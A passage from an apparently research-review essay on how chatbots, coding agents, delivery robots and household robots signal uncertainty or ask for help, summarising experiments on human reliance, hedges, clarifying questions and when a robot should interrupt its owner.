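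Explanations can cause a similar problem. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Sources and inconsistencies give people something specific to check, while a fluent explanation may just sound convincing. Raees and Papangelis looked at attempts to improve appropriate reliance more generally and found positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six.

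People may also grow used to hedges and ignore them. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked bilingual people hard geography questions and showed them only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Hedges reduced reliance, but the same people were more likely to disregard them in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in ordinary Japanese, so a hedge may be a weaker warning there. Participants never saw the full answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could pick out the AI's errors.

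### Hedges on the right moves and the wrong ones

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* tests the effect of hedges that contain information about which answers are wrong, unlike those in Kim and colleagues' study. In its puzzle task, a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place, but cannot see which pieces the AI picks up. An owner calling instructions to a robot from the next room is in much the same position.

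In the experiment, 210 people read recorded conversations from this task, took the instructor's side and said what they would do after each of the AI's moves. The AI, GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece in only 36 per cent of these moves. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | How confident the AI sounded (100 = highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
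| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| The message and a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| The message, a description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| The message, a description, and hedges wherever the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| The original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

With only the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The AI often just repeated the instruction, which gave them nothing to compare with it. A precise description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making the AI sound less confident. If the instruction was to place the striped piece and the AI described a spotted one, people could see the mistake. A household robot could help its owner in the same way by announcing "Blue mug, top cupboard" as it closes the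 door, even if it did not know it was wrong.

When hedges appeared only on wrong moves, acceptance of wrong moves fell by another 21 points, while acceptance of right moves fell by only 5. People who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. This is the clearest case in which hedges helped people reject wrong answers in particular. But the researchers could place the hedges this way because they knew which moves were wrong, and no real system can guarantee that it will never hedge on a right move.

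Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty made the AI sound just as doubtful but were much less useful. Of the moves they marked, 69 per cent were wrong, hardly more than the 64 per cent of all moves. When a right move carried one of these hedges, acceptance dropped from 87 to 49 per cent. When a wrong move had no hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56 to 62 per cent, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as a sign that the move was right. None of the differences between these hedges and the description alone was statistically significant, so the hedges may neither help nor harm. But the hedges people meet in practice are probably closer to this kind, since in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) about three quarters of models' wrong answers carried no hedge.

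Poorly targeted hedges would be more of a nuisance from a robot that is usually right. Suppose a robot puts away 20 dishes, two wrongly, and its owner reacts at the rates in the table. Compared with descriptions alone, hedges based on the model's uncertainty would lead the owner to question about three more correct placements per load and catch about one more error every seven loads. An owner who knew that the robot was usually right would probably accept more of its placements, but would still get many more false alarms than useful warnings.

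The participants judged recorded moves and never found out what their decisions would have led to, so they could not learn over time which hedges to ignore.

### Learning to read an AI's confidence

People can learn what an AI's stated confidence means if they get feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgement was correct. They did this 50 times, and the AI was right half the time. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

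| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for right answers, centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Higher for right answers, but too high overall | 55% | 87% |
| Higher for right answers, but too low overall | 62% | 88% |
| Lower for right answers | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers at first. By the end, they accepted only 19 per cent of wrong answers and 92 per cent of right ones, because they had learned to treat 60 per cent confidence as a warning. When the AI's confidence was reversed, 44 per cent of people never learned to do well, apparently because they could not give up the idea that a more confident AI is more likely to be right.

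Practice can therefore correct for overconfidence much as relabelling does, but neither helps if a robot is as confident about the mug as about the plates. The conditions in this experiment were also unusually favourable. Someone who used the AI's confidence perfectly could have judged 97 per cent of its answers correctly, and participants received all their feedback within minutes. The owner of a robot that is unsure about two dishes a day would need 25 days to see 50 cases, and would often not find out whether the robot was right until they opened the cupboard.

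### Asking before answering

A chatbot can also ask users clarifying questions about what they want before it answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after people answer such questions.

Each of 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a choice open to preference. When getting a smart lock, for example, participants had to have it installed within a week but could install it themselves or pay someone to do it. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout.

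Half of the participants received a recommendation straight away. For the other half, the AI first asked about their preferences in two of the three parts, and its recommendation matched their answers. Where it had not asked, the researchers chose an option at random. They had prepared the recommendations for both groups in advance, each about 200 words long.

Each person received three recommendations, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For instance, the AI might recommend a lock that someone could install themselves, as they wanted, but that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find every fault by comparing the recommendation with the requirements beside it. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a fault of this kind and only one spotted a factual error, so Zheng and colleagues did not use factual errors.

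| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time evaluating it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Feeling that the AI understood what mattered (7 = highest) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
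| Felt need to double-check (7 = highest) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences are significant. In Zheng and colleagues' statistical model, which reduces the influence of a few very long review times, people who had answered questions took 23% less time to review the recommendation. They were faster even when it contained no fault, so missed errors don't fully explain the time saved.

The questions raised acceptance of correct recommendations by 15 points and of faulty ones by 13. They made people more accepting in general, the opposite of a badly aimed hedge's effect, but no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

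Part of this increase was legitimate. People who had not answered questions often received options they didn't want, and they asked for changes to suit their taste in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent after questions. Turning down a faulty recommendation for reasons of taste still counted as a rejection, so the increase from 39 to 52 per cent overstates how much less carefully people checked. Stricter measures gave weaker evidence of the same effect. People described the planted fault in 38 per cent of faulty recommendations when they had not been asked questions and in 30 per cent when they had, a difference that was not significant.

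### Faults where the AI had asked

Better evidence that questions reduce scrutiny comes from comparing faults within the group that answered the AI's questions. These people accepted 60 per cent of recommendations when the fault was in a part the AI had asked about, and 43 per cent when it was in the part the AI had not asked about. They described the fault in 23 per cent of cases when the AI had asked about that part and in 37 per cent when it had not. Each of the 18 planted faults appeared equally often under both conditions, so these differences can't be due to some faults being easier to find.

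The 37 per cent is almost the same as the 38 per cent for people who answered no questions. People seem to have stayed as alert as before to faults in the part the AI had not asked about, but to have become less alert to faults in the part it had asked about.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. In conversation, a question and its answer help people establish that they understand each other, so participants may have felt the topic was settled. Or they may have looked less closely at a paragraph because it visibly matched what they had just chosen. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the AI asked about the same parts that it tailored to the person.

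A robot learner that asks good questions would combine the same two features. Suppose an owner has told it to keep glass out of a toddler's reach. It asks whether a new glass bowl belongs with the plates or the pans, and the owner says the pans. The robot then puts the bowl on the lowest shelf of the pan cupboard, which follows the answer but leaves the glass within the toddler's reach. The owner may be less likely to check the bowl than a dish the robot never mentioned, because they have just discussed it. If the robot treats not being corrected as approval, it will also learn that the low shelf is acceptable.

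After the experiment, Zheng and colleagues pointed out each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed it had still left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24 per cent of cases. Those who said they had only suspected a problem had left it unchanged in 90 per cent, about the same as those who had noticed nothing. Hindsight may have distorted these reports, but they suggest that people who only suspect a fault are unlikely to correct it.

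People who had answered questions accepted more recommendations than people who had not, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three items in the trust questionnaire. When Zheng and colleagues asked directly, however, 81 per cent of those who had answered questions agreed at least slightly that the questions made them trust the final response more. People's accounts of what affects their trust may be unreliable, or the effect may have been limited to the task in hand. People can also rely on AI for reasons that have little to do with trust. The eight students whom Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* relied heavily on AI they distrusted, because it was always available and would not judge them.

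### From advice to teaching

Chatbot users usually ask for help because they don't know the answer, while the owner of a kitchen robot knows where the mug goes. Revealing uncertainty should therefore be more useful when a person is teaching a robot. *Referential Uncertainty* describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people more selective about accepting recommendations but did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. An owner who hears "I'm not sure about this mug" can tell the robot where it goes without looking anything up. Kim and colleagues' participants had to do research before a hedge could help them, so their results may understate how much a hedge could help someone teaching a robot.

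Written advice is easier to check than a robot's work. Zheng and colleagues' participants had the recommendation and the requirements side by side and knew they were supposed to compare them, yet they still accepted about half of the faulty recommendations after answering questions. A bowl behind a cupboard door is harder to inspect, and the robot's owner is busy with other things. Questions could therefore reduce scrutiny more at home. However, the participants did not have to live with their choices, and an owner with a toddler may take more care.

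People can also reject a wrong answer without correcting it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who answered "no" when the AI had said "yes" gave it nothing to learn from. Zheng and colleagues' participants could write requests for changes, the closest thing to a correction in these experiments. They wrote requests for 54 per cent of the recommendations made without questions and 40 per cent of those made after questions.

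A robot that learned from such exchanges would receive 14 fewer requests for every 100 tasks. But it would also receive 200 answers to its questions, and some of the missing requests would have been about preferences those answers already covered. Asking would probably teach the robot much more about what its owner wants, though the owner might correct fewer of the mistakes it made in carrying out the answers.

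## What people do outside the laboratory

In the chatbot experiments, researchers chose the answers that participants read and deliberately included many wrong ones. In ordinary use, people ask their own questions, and nobody plants mistakes in the answers. Records of these conversations show how people respond to hedges, but not how they would have responded without the hedges.

### After a chatbot hedges

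Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Some came from conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly, and the rest from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers see their chats. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified each of these responses as accepting the answer (the user carried on), checking it (the user asked for a source or for confirmation, such as "Are you sure?"), or challenging it (the user said it was wrong or proposed something else). Users checked or challenged 28.7 per cent of these answers.

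Biswas and Lin used lists of phrases to find answers that contained hedges. They then compared the responses by means of a relative risk ratio, which for checking is

(checking ÷ accepting, after hedged answers) / (checking ÷ accepting, after other answers)

Suppose 20 users check an unhedged answer for every 100 who accept it. A ratio of 1.10 then means that 22 users check a hedged answer for every 100 who accept it. A ratio of 1 means there is no difference. The ratio for challenging works the same way.

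| Type of conversation | Checking after a hedge | Challenging after a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Technical help | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Seeking information | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Writing | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Practical guidance | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Overall, after a hedge, users asked for confirmation slightly more often and disputed the answer very slightly more often. The difference between the two ratios is statistically significant in the combined data, but not in either collection of conversations alone.

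Technical help is the exception. For every 100 responses, users checked hedged technical answers about 1.3 more times and challenged them about 2.9 fewer times than other technical answers. The drop in challenges was clear, but the increase in checking narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. Together, these differences mean that users accepted hedged answers about 1.6 percentage points more often.

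This matters for a machine that learns from its users, because people often give the right answer when they challenge it, but never when they only ask "Are you sure?" If people responded to a kitchen robot in the same way, its owner would be slightly more likely to ask whether the mug really goes in the cupboard, and slightly less likely to say that it goes on the hook.

### Why hedged answers may differ anyway

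The hedges were not assigned at random. A chatbot may hedge more on hard questions, and users may check more on those questions whether or not it hedges. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic, the kind of request, the length of the answer, the model and the stage of the conversation, but they could not adjust for how hard the question was or whether the answer was right.

The drop in technical challenges has several possible explanations, which can't be distinguished using the logs. "It may be the cable" is hard to contradict, so a user might try another cable and report back, which would count as accepting the answer. Chatbots may also hedge most about faults that users don't understand well enough to dispute. Or hedging may make people less inclined to argue.

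Logs also leave out most of what people do about an answer. Someone who reads a hedge, checks another source and finds that the chatbot was right will probably just carry on, as will someone who never checked. Users who gave up and left are missing too, because every pair needs a next message. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedges seemed to help mainly by leading people to check other sources, which these logs don't record.

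The measurements are also rough. A human coder reviewed about 20 answers that the phrase lists had marked as hedged, and only 72 per cent expressed uncertainty. Such errors usually make an association look weaker than it is. The labels for checking and challenging were more accurate, at 89 and 92 per cent correct, but only one person reviewed them, and nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

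Even if the true association is somewhat stronger, whether a user questions an answer seems to depend much more on the user and the task than on hedges such as "I think". In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged the answer in more than 70 per cent of those exchanges. Such conversations were nearly three times as common in technical help as in writing.

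People scrutinized a chatbot's answers more when it stated its limits more strongly. After disclaimers, which set out conditions or limits on an answer, the ratios were 1.47 for checking and 1.67 for challenging. Chatbots may add disclaimers mostly to answers that people would question anyway, so this doesn't prove that a blunt warning works better than a hedge.

A user who does want to check often has little to go on. About 32 per cent of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a web address. (The records sometimes leave out sources that users could see on the screen.)

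### A coding agent that stops to ask

Programmers who use a coding agent, software that writes and runs code for them, are closer to the owner of a household robot. They give the agent a job, watch it work and can step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

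Many of the agent's stops had little to do with ignorance. In 35 per cent, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12 per cent it needed a password or other access. In 13 per cent, it stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions).

More experienced users relied on the agent more and also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of the agent's turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic suggests that people who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while those who let the agent run must step in when it goes wrong.

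These figures compare different users, and people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before gaining much experience. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that someone who relies on a machine more will correct it less. They don't show whether the agent's questions contributed to either change or the answers improved its work. Claude itself also classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping.

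### A robot with a peephole

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested whether strangers would help a robot that seemed unsure. They built a white box on wheels, about 60 centimetres high, with a sign saying it was making a delivery. They steered it by remote control to a puddle full of leaves on a university campus in Sydney, where it stopped as though unsure whether the way was safe.

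Two binocular-like lenses then flipped open on top. Anyone who bent down and looked in saw a description of the problem, a request for help and the robot's view of the path with the puddle coloured in. People could answer aloud. One researcher listened and chose a reply for the screen, and another drove the robot on. Yu and colleagues avoided spoken requests because they did not want passers-by to feel obliged to help.

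The robot spent 15.5 hours at three locations. (Yu and colleagues report nine days in total, but the days they list for each location add up to eleven.) People helped it 29 times, 12 times alone and 17 times in groups. Mostly they told the robot that it was safe to go on, but four cleared the path and two gave it a push.

This is very little help for the number of people who walked past. The table combines the published counts of foot traffic, which come from 15 minutes of video at each location, with the hours the robot spent there:

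| Location | Estimated passers-by | Times people helped | Passers-by for each time | Times per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement at the edge of campus | 2,850 | 14 | 200 | 2.2 |
| Main path to public transport | 9,310 | 10 | 930 | 1.8 |
| Courtyard | 1,050 | 5 | 210 | 1.4 |
| Total | 13,200 | 29 | 455 | 1.9 |

The main path had about four times as much foot traffic as the pavement, but people gave no more help per hour there. A real delivery robot that depended on this signal would have waited about half an hour for each answer, or somewhat less excluding the time spent on interviews and resetting the robot.

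Yu and colleagues tried to attract more attention by adding a flagpole that waved, turned and nodded, and later a two-note beep. The flag made no clear difference, and the beep drew more glances but not significantly more help.

Interviews with 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on help explain this. Nine had not realised it needed anything, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood it was in difficulty but left it alone, five because it belonged to somebody else, three because they felt unqualified, and one because they thought it would be "rude to touch it".

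Most passers-by never noticed that the robot was unsure, so disclosing its doubt could not lead them to teach it better. Only people curious enough to bend down and look could see the doubt, so the low numbers mainly reflect how few people investigate a silent box. An owner at home would not worry about whose robot it was, but could just as easily mistake an unexplained pause for something else.

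### Why helpers said they trusted it more

Yu and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who had helped. Ten said they trusted the robot more after seeing its uncertainty, six said it made little difference, and one trusted it less. It is surprising that so few lost trust, since anyone would recognise the obstacle at once.

Some helpers thought the robot showed intelligence by recognising its doubt and asking for help. Five people thought the robot was gathering information for its training, and one expected it to solve the same problem by itself next time. Three trusted it more because people still had a say in what it did, and one of these was reassured that the robot was "not completely taking over the world".

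That last reason differs from trust in the sense of expecting a machine to help achieve one's goals. A person may feel safer around a robot because it is less capable than they feared, and still not want it to carry their shopping.

The ten were also a highly selected group. They were curious enough to stop and kind enough to help, and many enjoyed the encounter. A researcher was driving the robot, so it then moved off as if it had understood them. They weren't waiting for a delivery, so its hesitation didn't inconvenience them. Yu and colleagues asked about trust only afterwards, in interviews of three to seven minutes, and report no comparable answers from people who walked on. The interviews are good evidence that admitting doubt need not put off people who choose to help, but not of its effect on passers-by in general.

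Four people said they had helped partly because their answer might help the robot learn, although it learned nothing. If other people share this motive, a robot that does learn could get help more easily, at least until people notice that it keeps stopping at the same obstacle.

### Robots that ask aloud

Spoken requests seem to get more help. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Weiss and colleagues in which a robot asked about 100 people in the street for directions, and 36 gave them. Yu and colleagues argue that their own robot kept people's interest better, since only two of the 29 people who looked through the peephole left without helping. But that claim contradicts their results, in which all 29 cases ended in help and two of the helpers never looked in. They also counted an encounter only if someone engaged in order to assist, so the count may omit people who looked in and left without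 helping.

The two rates of help are not directly comparable either, since Weiss and colleagues' robot addressed people one at a time while most people passing the peephole never noticed it. But the gap between about one in three and one in several hundred is so large that speaking to people probably explains a good part of it. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) reports similar evidence from a shopping mall in Japan, where roughly half of the people ignored a humanoid robot unless it spoke and asked them not to.

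People also help robots that disclose nothing. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* reports that some passers-by in Estonia freed delivery robots stuck in snow, and that in a US city some people helped and others walked past. Passers-by can see that a robot spinning its wheels in snow is stuck, but a robot that has stopped because it cannot interpret a puddle just looks parked. The researchers in Estonia worried that delivery companies were getting free labour from the public.

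*Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) lists factors that earlier research found to influence people's willingness to help a robot, including what they are doing at the time, whether the robot seems legitimate and safe, how competent they think it is and how much they trust it. Trust may therefore come before help as well as after it, which is another reason not to assume that the encounter produced all the trust that Yu and colleagues' helpers expressed.

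### When many machines ask at once

Driverless cars send questions about confusing situations to their company's remote staff rather than to passers-by. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how this went wrong during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is safe. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights in one day, and so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed. The cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

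Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is plenty if the cars become unsure at different times, but if all 43 asked at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait more than 21 minutes. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the stranded cars were blocking others, so staff who dealt with each car separately might not have been able to clear the jam.

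Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. After the power cut, it began to revise them and gave the cars more information about outages so they could act more decisively. Each request may have been sensible on its own, but together they did harm. A household robot could cause a similar problem on a small scale after its owner moves house, when it may be unsure about every dish on the same evening.

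The public sees little of this kind of disclosure. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven US companies about their remote staff and, when it announced the results, accused the industry of a "stunning lack of transparency". Someone watching a car pause at a junction usually can't tell whether it is waiting for traffic or for advice from remote staff.

### What people say they want to know

People who are asked about robots in the abstract generally want them to be open about their limits. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to support mental wellbeing, one participant wanted the robot to explain what it could offer, its limits and its risks. In *REX* (2024), people wanted a household robot to tell them whenever it had dealt with a problem on its own or found a risk to their privacy. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020),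 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. They thought it should explain itself in all six conditions, regardless of what its movements had already shown.

People can easily say yes to more information in a survey, so a better test is what they ask about when they have to choose. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want such a robot to answer.

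| Type of question | Share of questions | Importance (5 = highest) |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly the robot did | 21.4% | – |
| Why it did something | 9.8% | 3.58 |
| What could go wrong and how it makes sure it is right | 6.1% | 4.01 |
| What it believes, feels or likes | 6.2% | 3.53 |

People rated questions about possible problems as the most important, but seldom asked them. Questions about the robot's confidence were rarer still, and fell into a miscellaneous group that seems to have contained only 14 questions, under 1 per cent of the total. Some people wanted the robot to consult them before acting, and asked questions such as "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?"

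The ratings are limited evidence, because people scored only the questions they had thought of themselves, and the averages that Wachowiak and colleagues compared were all above 3.5. They also judged the robots from videos and written reports, and saw each task only once. Wachowiak and colleagues expect people's questions to change as they get used to a robot, perhaps from what it can do to why it has done something unusual.

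None of these surveys followed their respondents into a situation where they could act on a disclosure, so any comparison with behaviour is indirect. The comparison still suggests that people can want to know about a machine's doubts without acting on them. Chatbot users changed their responses only slightly after a hedge. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, 21 people who saw how uncertain the AI was never checked its answers, including 12 who had the detailed step-by-step display. The stated wishes can still be sincere, since someone can reasonably want a warning about every doubtful dish and act only on the ones that might break.

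What people say about how a robot should ask for help can also conflict with what works. Yu and colleagues report that people in their earlier laboratory research found a robot's spoken requests for help impolite, which is partly why the researchers built a silent peephole. But when Weiss and colleagues' robot approached people in the street, about a third of them gave it directions.

In the survey of household questions, the 76 participants with little experience of robots asked more often than the other 24 about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, and less often about what might go wrong. This suggests that if a kitchen robot reveals its uncertainty only when asked, the people who know least about robots will be the least likely to hear that it was guessing about the mug.

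## Design choices for systems that learn from their users

The designers of a kitchen robot have to decide when it should raise a doubt without being asked, and how its owner can respond.

### When to ask

A robot should ask when the mistakes an answer would prevent are likely to cost more than the interruption. Let p be the chance that the robot is about to make a mistake, L the cost of that mistake, n the number of later cases the answer would also settle, and c the cost of interrupting. The robot should ask when

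p × L × (1 + n) > c

Suppose the robot has a 20 per cent chance of putting the blue mug in the wrong place. Its owner would then spend five minutes looking for the mug, whereas answering a question takes two minutes. For a single load of dishes, an answer saves 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute on average, so the robot should not ask. If the answer also settles three later loads, it saves 0.2 × 5 × 4 = 4 minutes on average, so the robot should ask. In a holiday flat, where an answer would settle almost no later loads, the robot should usually guess. This fits Sagheb and colleagues' finding that hiding uncertainty can be best in short tasks.

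The rule assumes that p matches the robot's real error rate, that the owner answers correctly, that the tenth question is no more tiring than the first, and that asking doesn't make the owner check less afterwards. It also treats every later case as another chance of the same loss, but n should count only the cases that would arise before someone noticed the mistake. An owner who saw the mug in the wrong place on the first evening might move it, which would teach the robot without a question. Questions are therefore most useful where mistakes are hard to notice, such as when the robot puts things away behind cupboard doors.

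An error in p can easily reverse the decision. A robot that wrongly put its chance of a mistake at 5 per cent would expect asking to save only 0.05 × 5 × 4 = 1 minute, so it would not ask. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested whether language models that can process images make this decision well. They simulated robot-arm failures with planted causes and let six small open models either choose a repair or ask a person what had gone wrong. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong one carried 10 more, and a question usually carried 3.

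A model should ask a person who always answers correctly whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 30 per cent. The simulated person named the right cause in 80 per cent of answers, gave a useless answer in 15 per cent and named a wrong cause in 5 per cent, which raises the threshold to 41 per cent.

The models' decisions about whether to ask did not follow the costs. After failed grasps, Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, whether a question cost 1 unit or 10, while Llama 3.2 asked in fewer than 30 per cent of cases at every cost. Qwen2.5-VL also gave a confidence of 50 for every failed grasp, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence. Larger models may do better, but designers can follow this advice with any model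 by checking a sample of its answers. Conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo, also uses checked answers, but it aims for a chosen success rate and does not account for the cost of a mistake or a question.

A robot should check its own sensors before it interrupts anyone with a question. If a kitchen robot drops a bowl, for example, it should first check its grip force. When an object slipped from the simulated gripper, a simple program using force measurements identified the cause 99 per cent of the time, but no program using camera images was right more than about 55 per cent of the time. Four of the six language models also diagnosed these failures better than a fixed guess once they received the force measurements as ten lines of text.

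Some systems decide whether to ask based on uncertainty alone. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) compares the entropy of a person's possible goals with a cost of interrupting that grows with the logarithm of the number of goals. An even split between two places therefore counts as much as an even split among eight, and uncertainty about a glass bowl counts no more than uncertainty about a plastic one. Uncertainty can also be a poor guide to p. In a driving simulation described in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), a method based on uncertainty failed to predict a safety violation and kept asking for help at places the software could already handle.

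Limiting questions is one way to prevent fatigue. *PACT* (2026) trains a robot assistant using a scoring system in which c is the penalty for asking. The robot scores 1 for acting correctly without asking, 1 − c for a necessary question, −c for a needless one and −1 for failing to ask when it should have. It should therefore ask only if the chance that it needs the answer exceeds (1 + c)/3, or 40 per cent when c is 0.2. The system also has a daily limit on questions. A kitchen robot with such a limit should save its questions for the dishes where p × L × (1 + n) is largest.

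### Whether a person can help

Even an accurate estimate of p isn't enough for a robot to predict whether interrupting someone will help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict how well a robot would progress alone and how much a person's help would achieve. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they checked the labels it gave to objects. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it asked for help under fixed conditions, such as when it had barely moved for 12 seconds. In the third, the trained software determined when it asked.

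| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

People performed significantly better and reported significantly less workload with learned timing than in either of the other sessions. Trust did not differ significantly, so an experiment that measured only trust would have missed these benefits. The robot did not learn from the participants during these sessions, so the results concern the timing of requests, not teaching.

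### The specific gap or a general warning

A robot can state its limits once, at the start, or point out each doubtful case. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach with a robot waiter that seated people and took their orders. The analysis covered 113 people. One version of the robot began by explaining what it could do and warning that it might misunderstand people. Compared with a version that only apologised after a problem, the opening explanation raised enjoyment from 3.34 to 3.93 on a five-point scale and willingness to use the robot again from 3.48 to 4.00. Trust in the robot's performance did not change significantly. A third version, which explained its limits only when problems arose, did not differ significantly from the one that only apologised.

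An opening statement can therefore make a robot more pleasant to use, but it doesn't tell the owner which dish to check. The scout robot's confidence figures helped people find doubtful reports, but not the faulty part that caused them. A kitchen robot should name the item and the missing fact, as in "I don't know whether this bowl can go near the hob."

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does something similar for long answers from a language model. The system looks for doubtful words, sentences and passages, and for statements that seem to conflict. It then estimates how likely each factual item is to be supported, highlights the doubtful ones in the text and lists them, most doubtful first. Clicking on an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong, what evidence would settle it and what the reader could do next, such as search the web or put off a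 decision.

Eighteen people used U-Lens on one answer and simple labels on another. The labels marked each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants had to check five items before passing the answer to an imaginary teammate.

| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on items without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
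| Mental demand (7 = highest) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All these differences are significant except the one in correct judgements. (An average of exactly 1.75 is impossible with 18 people but possible with 16, so the figures for checks apparently leave out two participants.) U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check. Nearly every item they checked with it contained a real error, yet they still misjudged more than a quarter of these items. Readers who don't know the answer still have to work out whether a doubtful statement is true. The owner of a kitchen robot usually knows where the mug goes, so a robot that shows more clearly what it is unsure about may help its teacher more than U-Lens helped these readers.

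U-Lens differed from the labels in its ranking, precision, explanations and advice, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered. Eight participants said the explanations were too long or repetitive. That supports showing a short signal first, with details for anyone who wants them.

### Words, light, touch or motion

The right signal depends on what the person is doing. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that uses an electric carving knife beside people who are busy with other jobs in a noisy room. The designers chose lights because workers might not hear a spoken message or watch every cut.

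The robot can't easily see whether a cut has worked, so it compares photographs of the meat from before and after. If the knife hits a bone, it tends to drag the meat along. The program measures the average distance d that the corners of a box around the meat have moved, and converts it into an uncertainty between 0 and 1:

uncertainty = tanh(βd)

The designers choose β, which sets how sensitive the uncertainty measure is. In trials, a movement of 1.1 centimetres gave an uncertainty of 12 per cent, and a movement of 4.5 centimetres gave 93 per cent. When uncertainty exceeds a set threshold, a light turns red to call a worker over.

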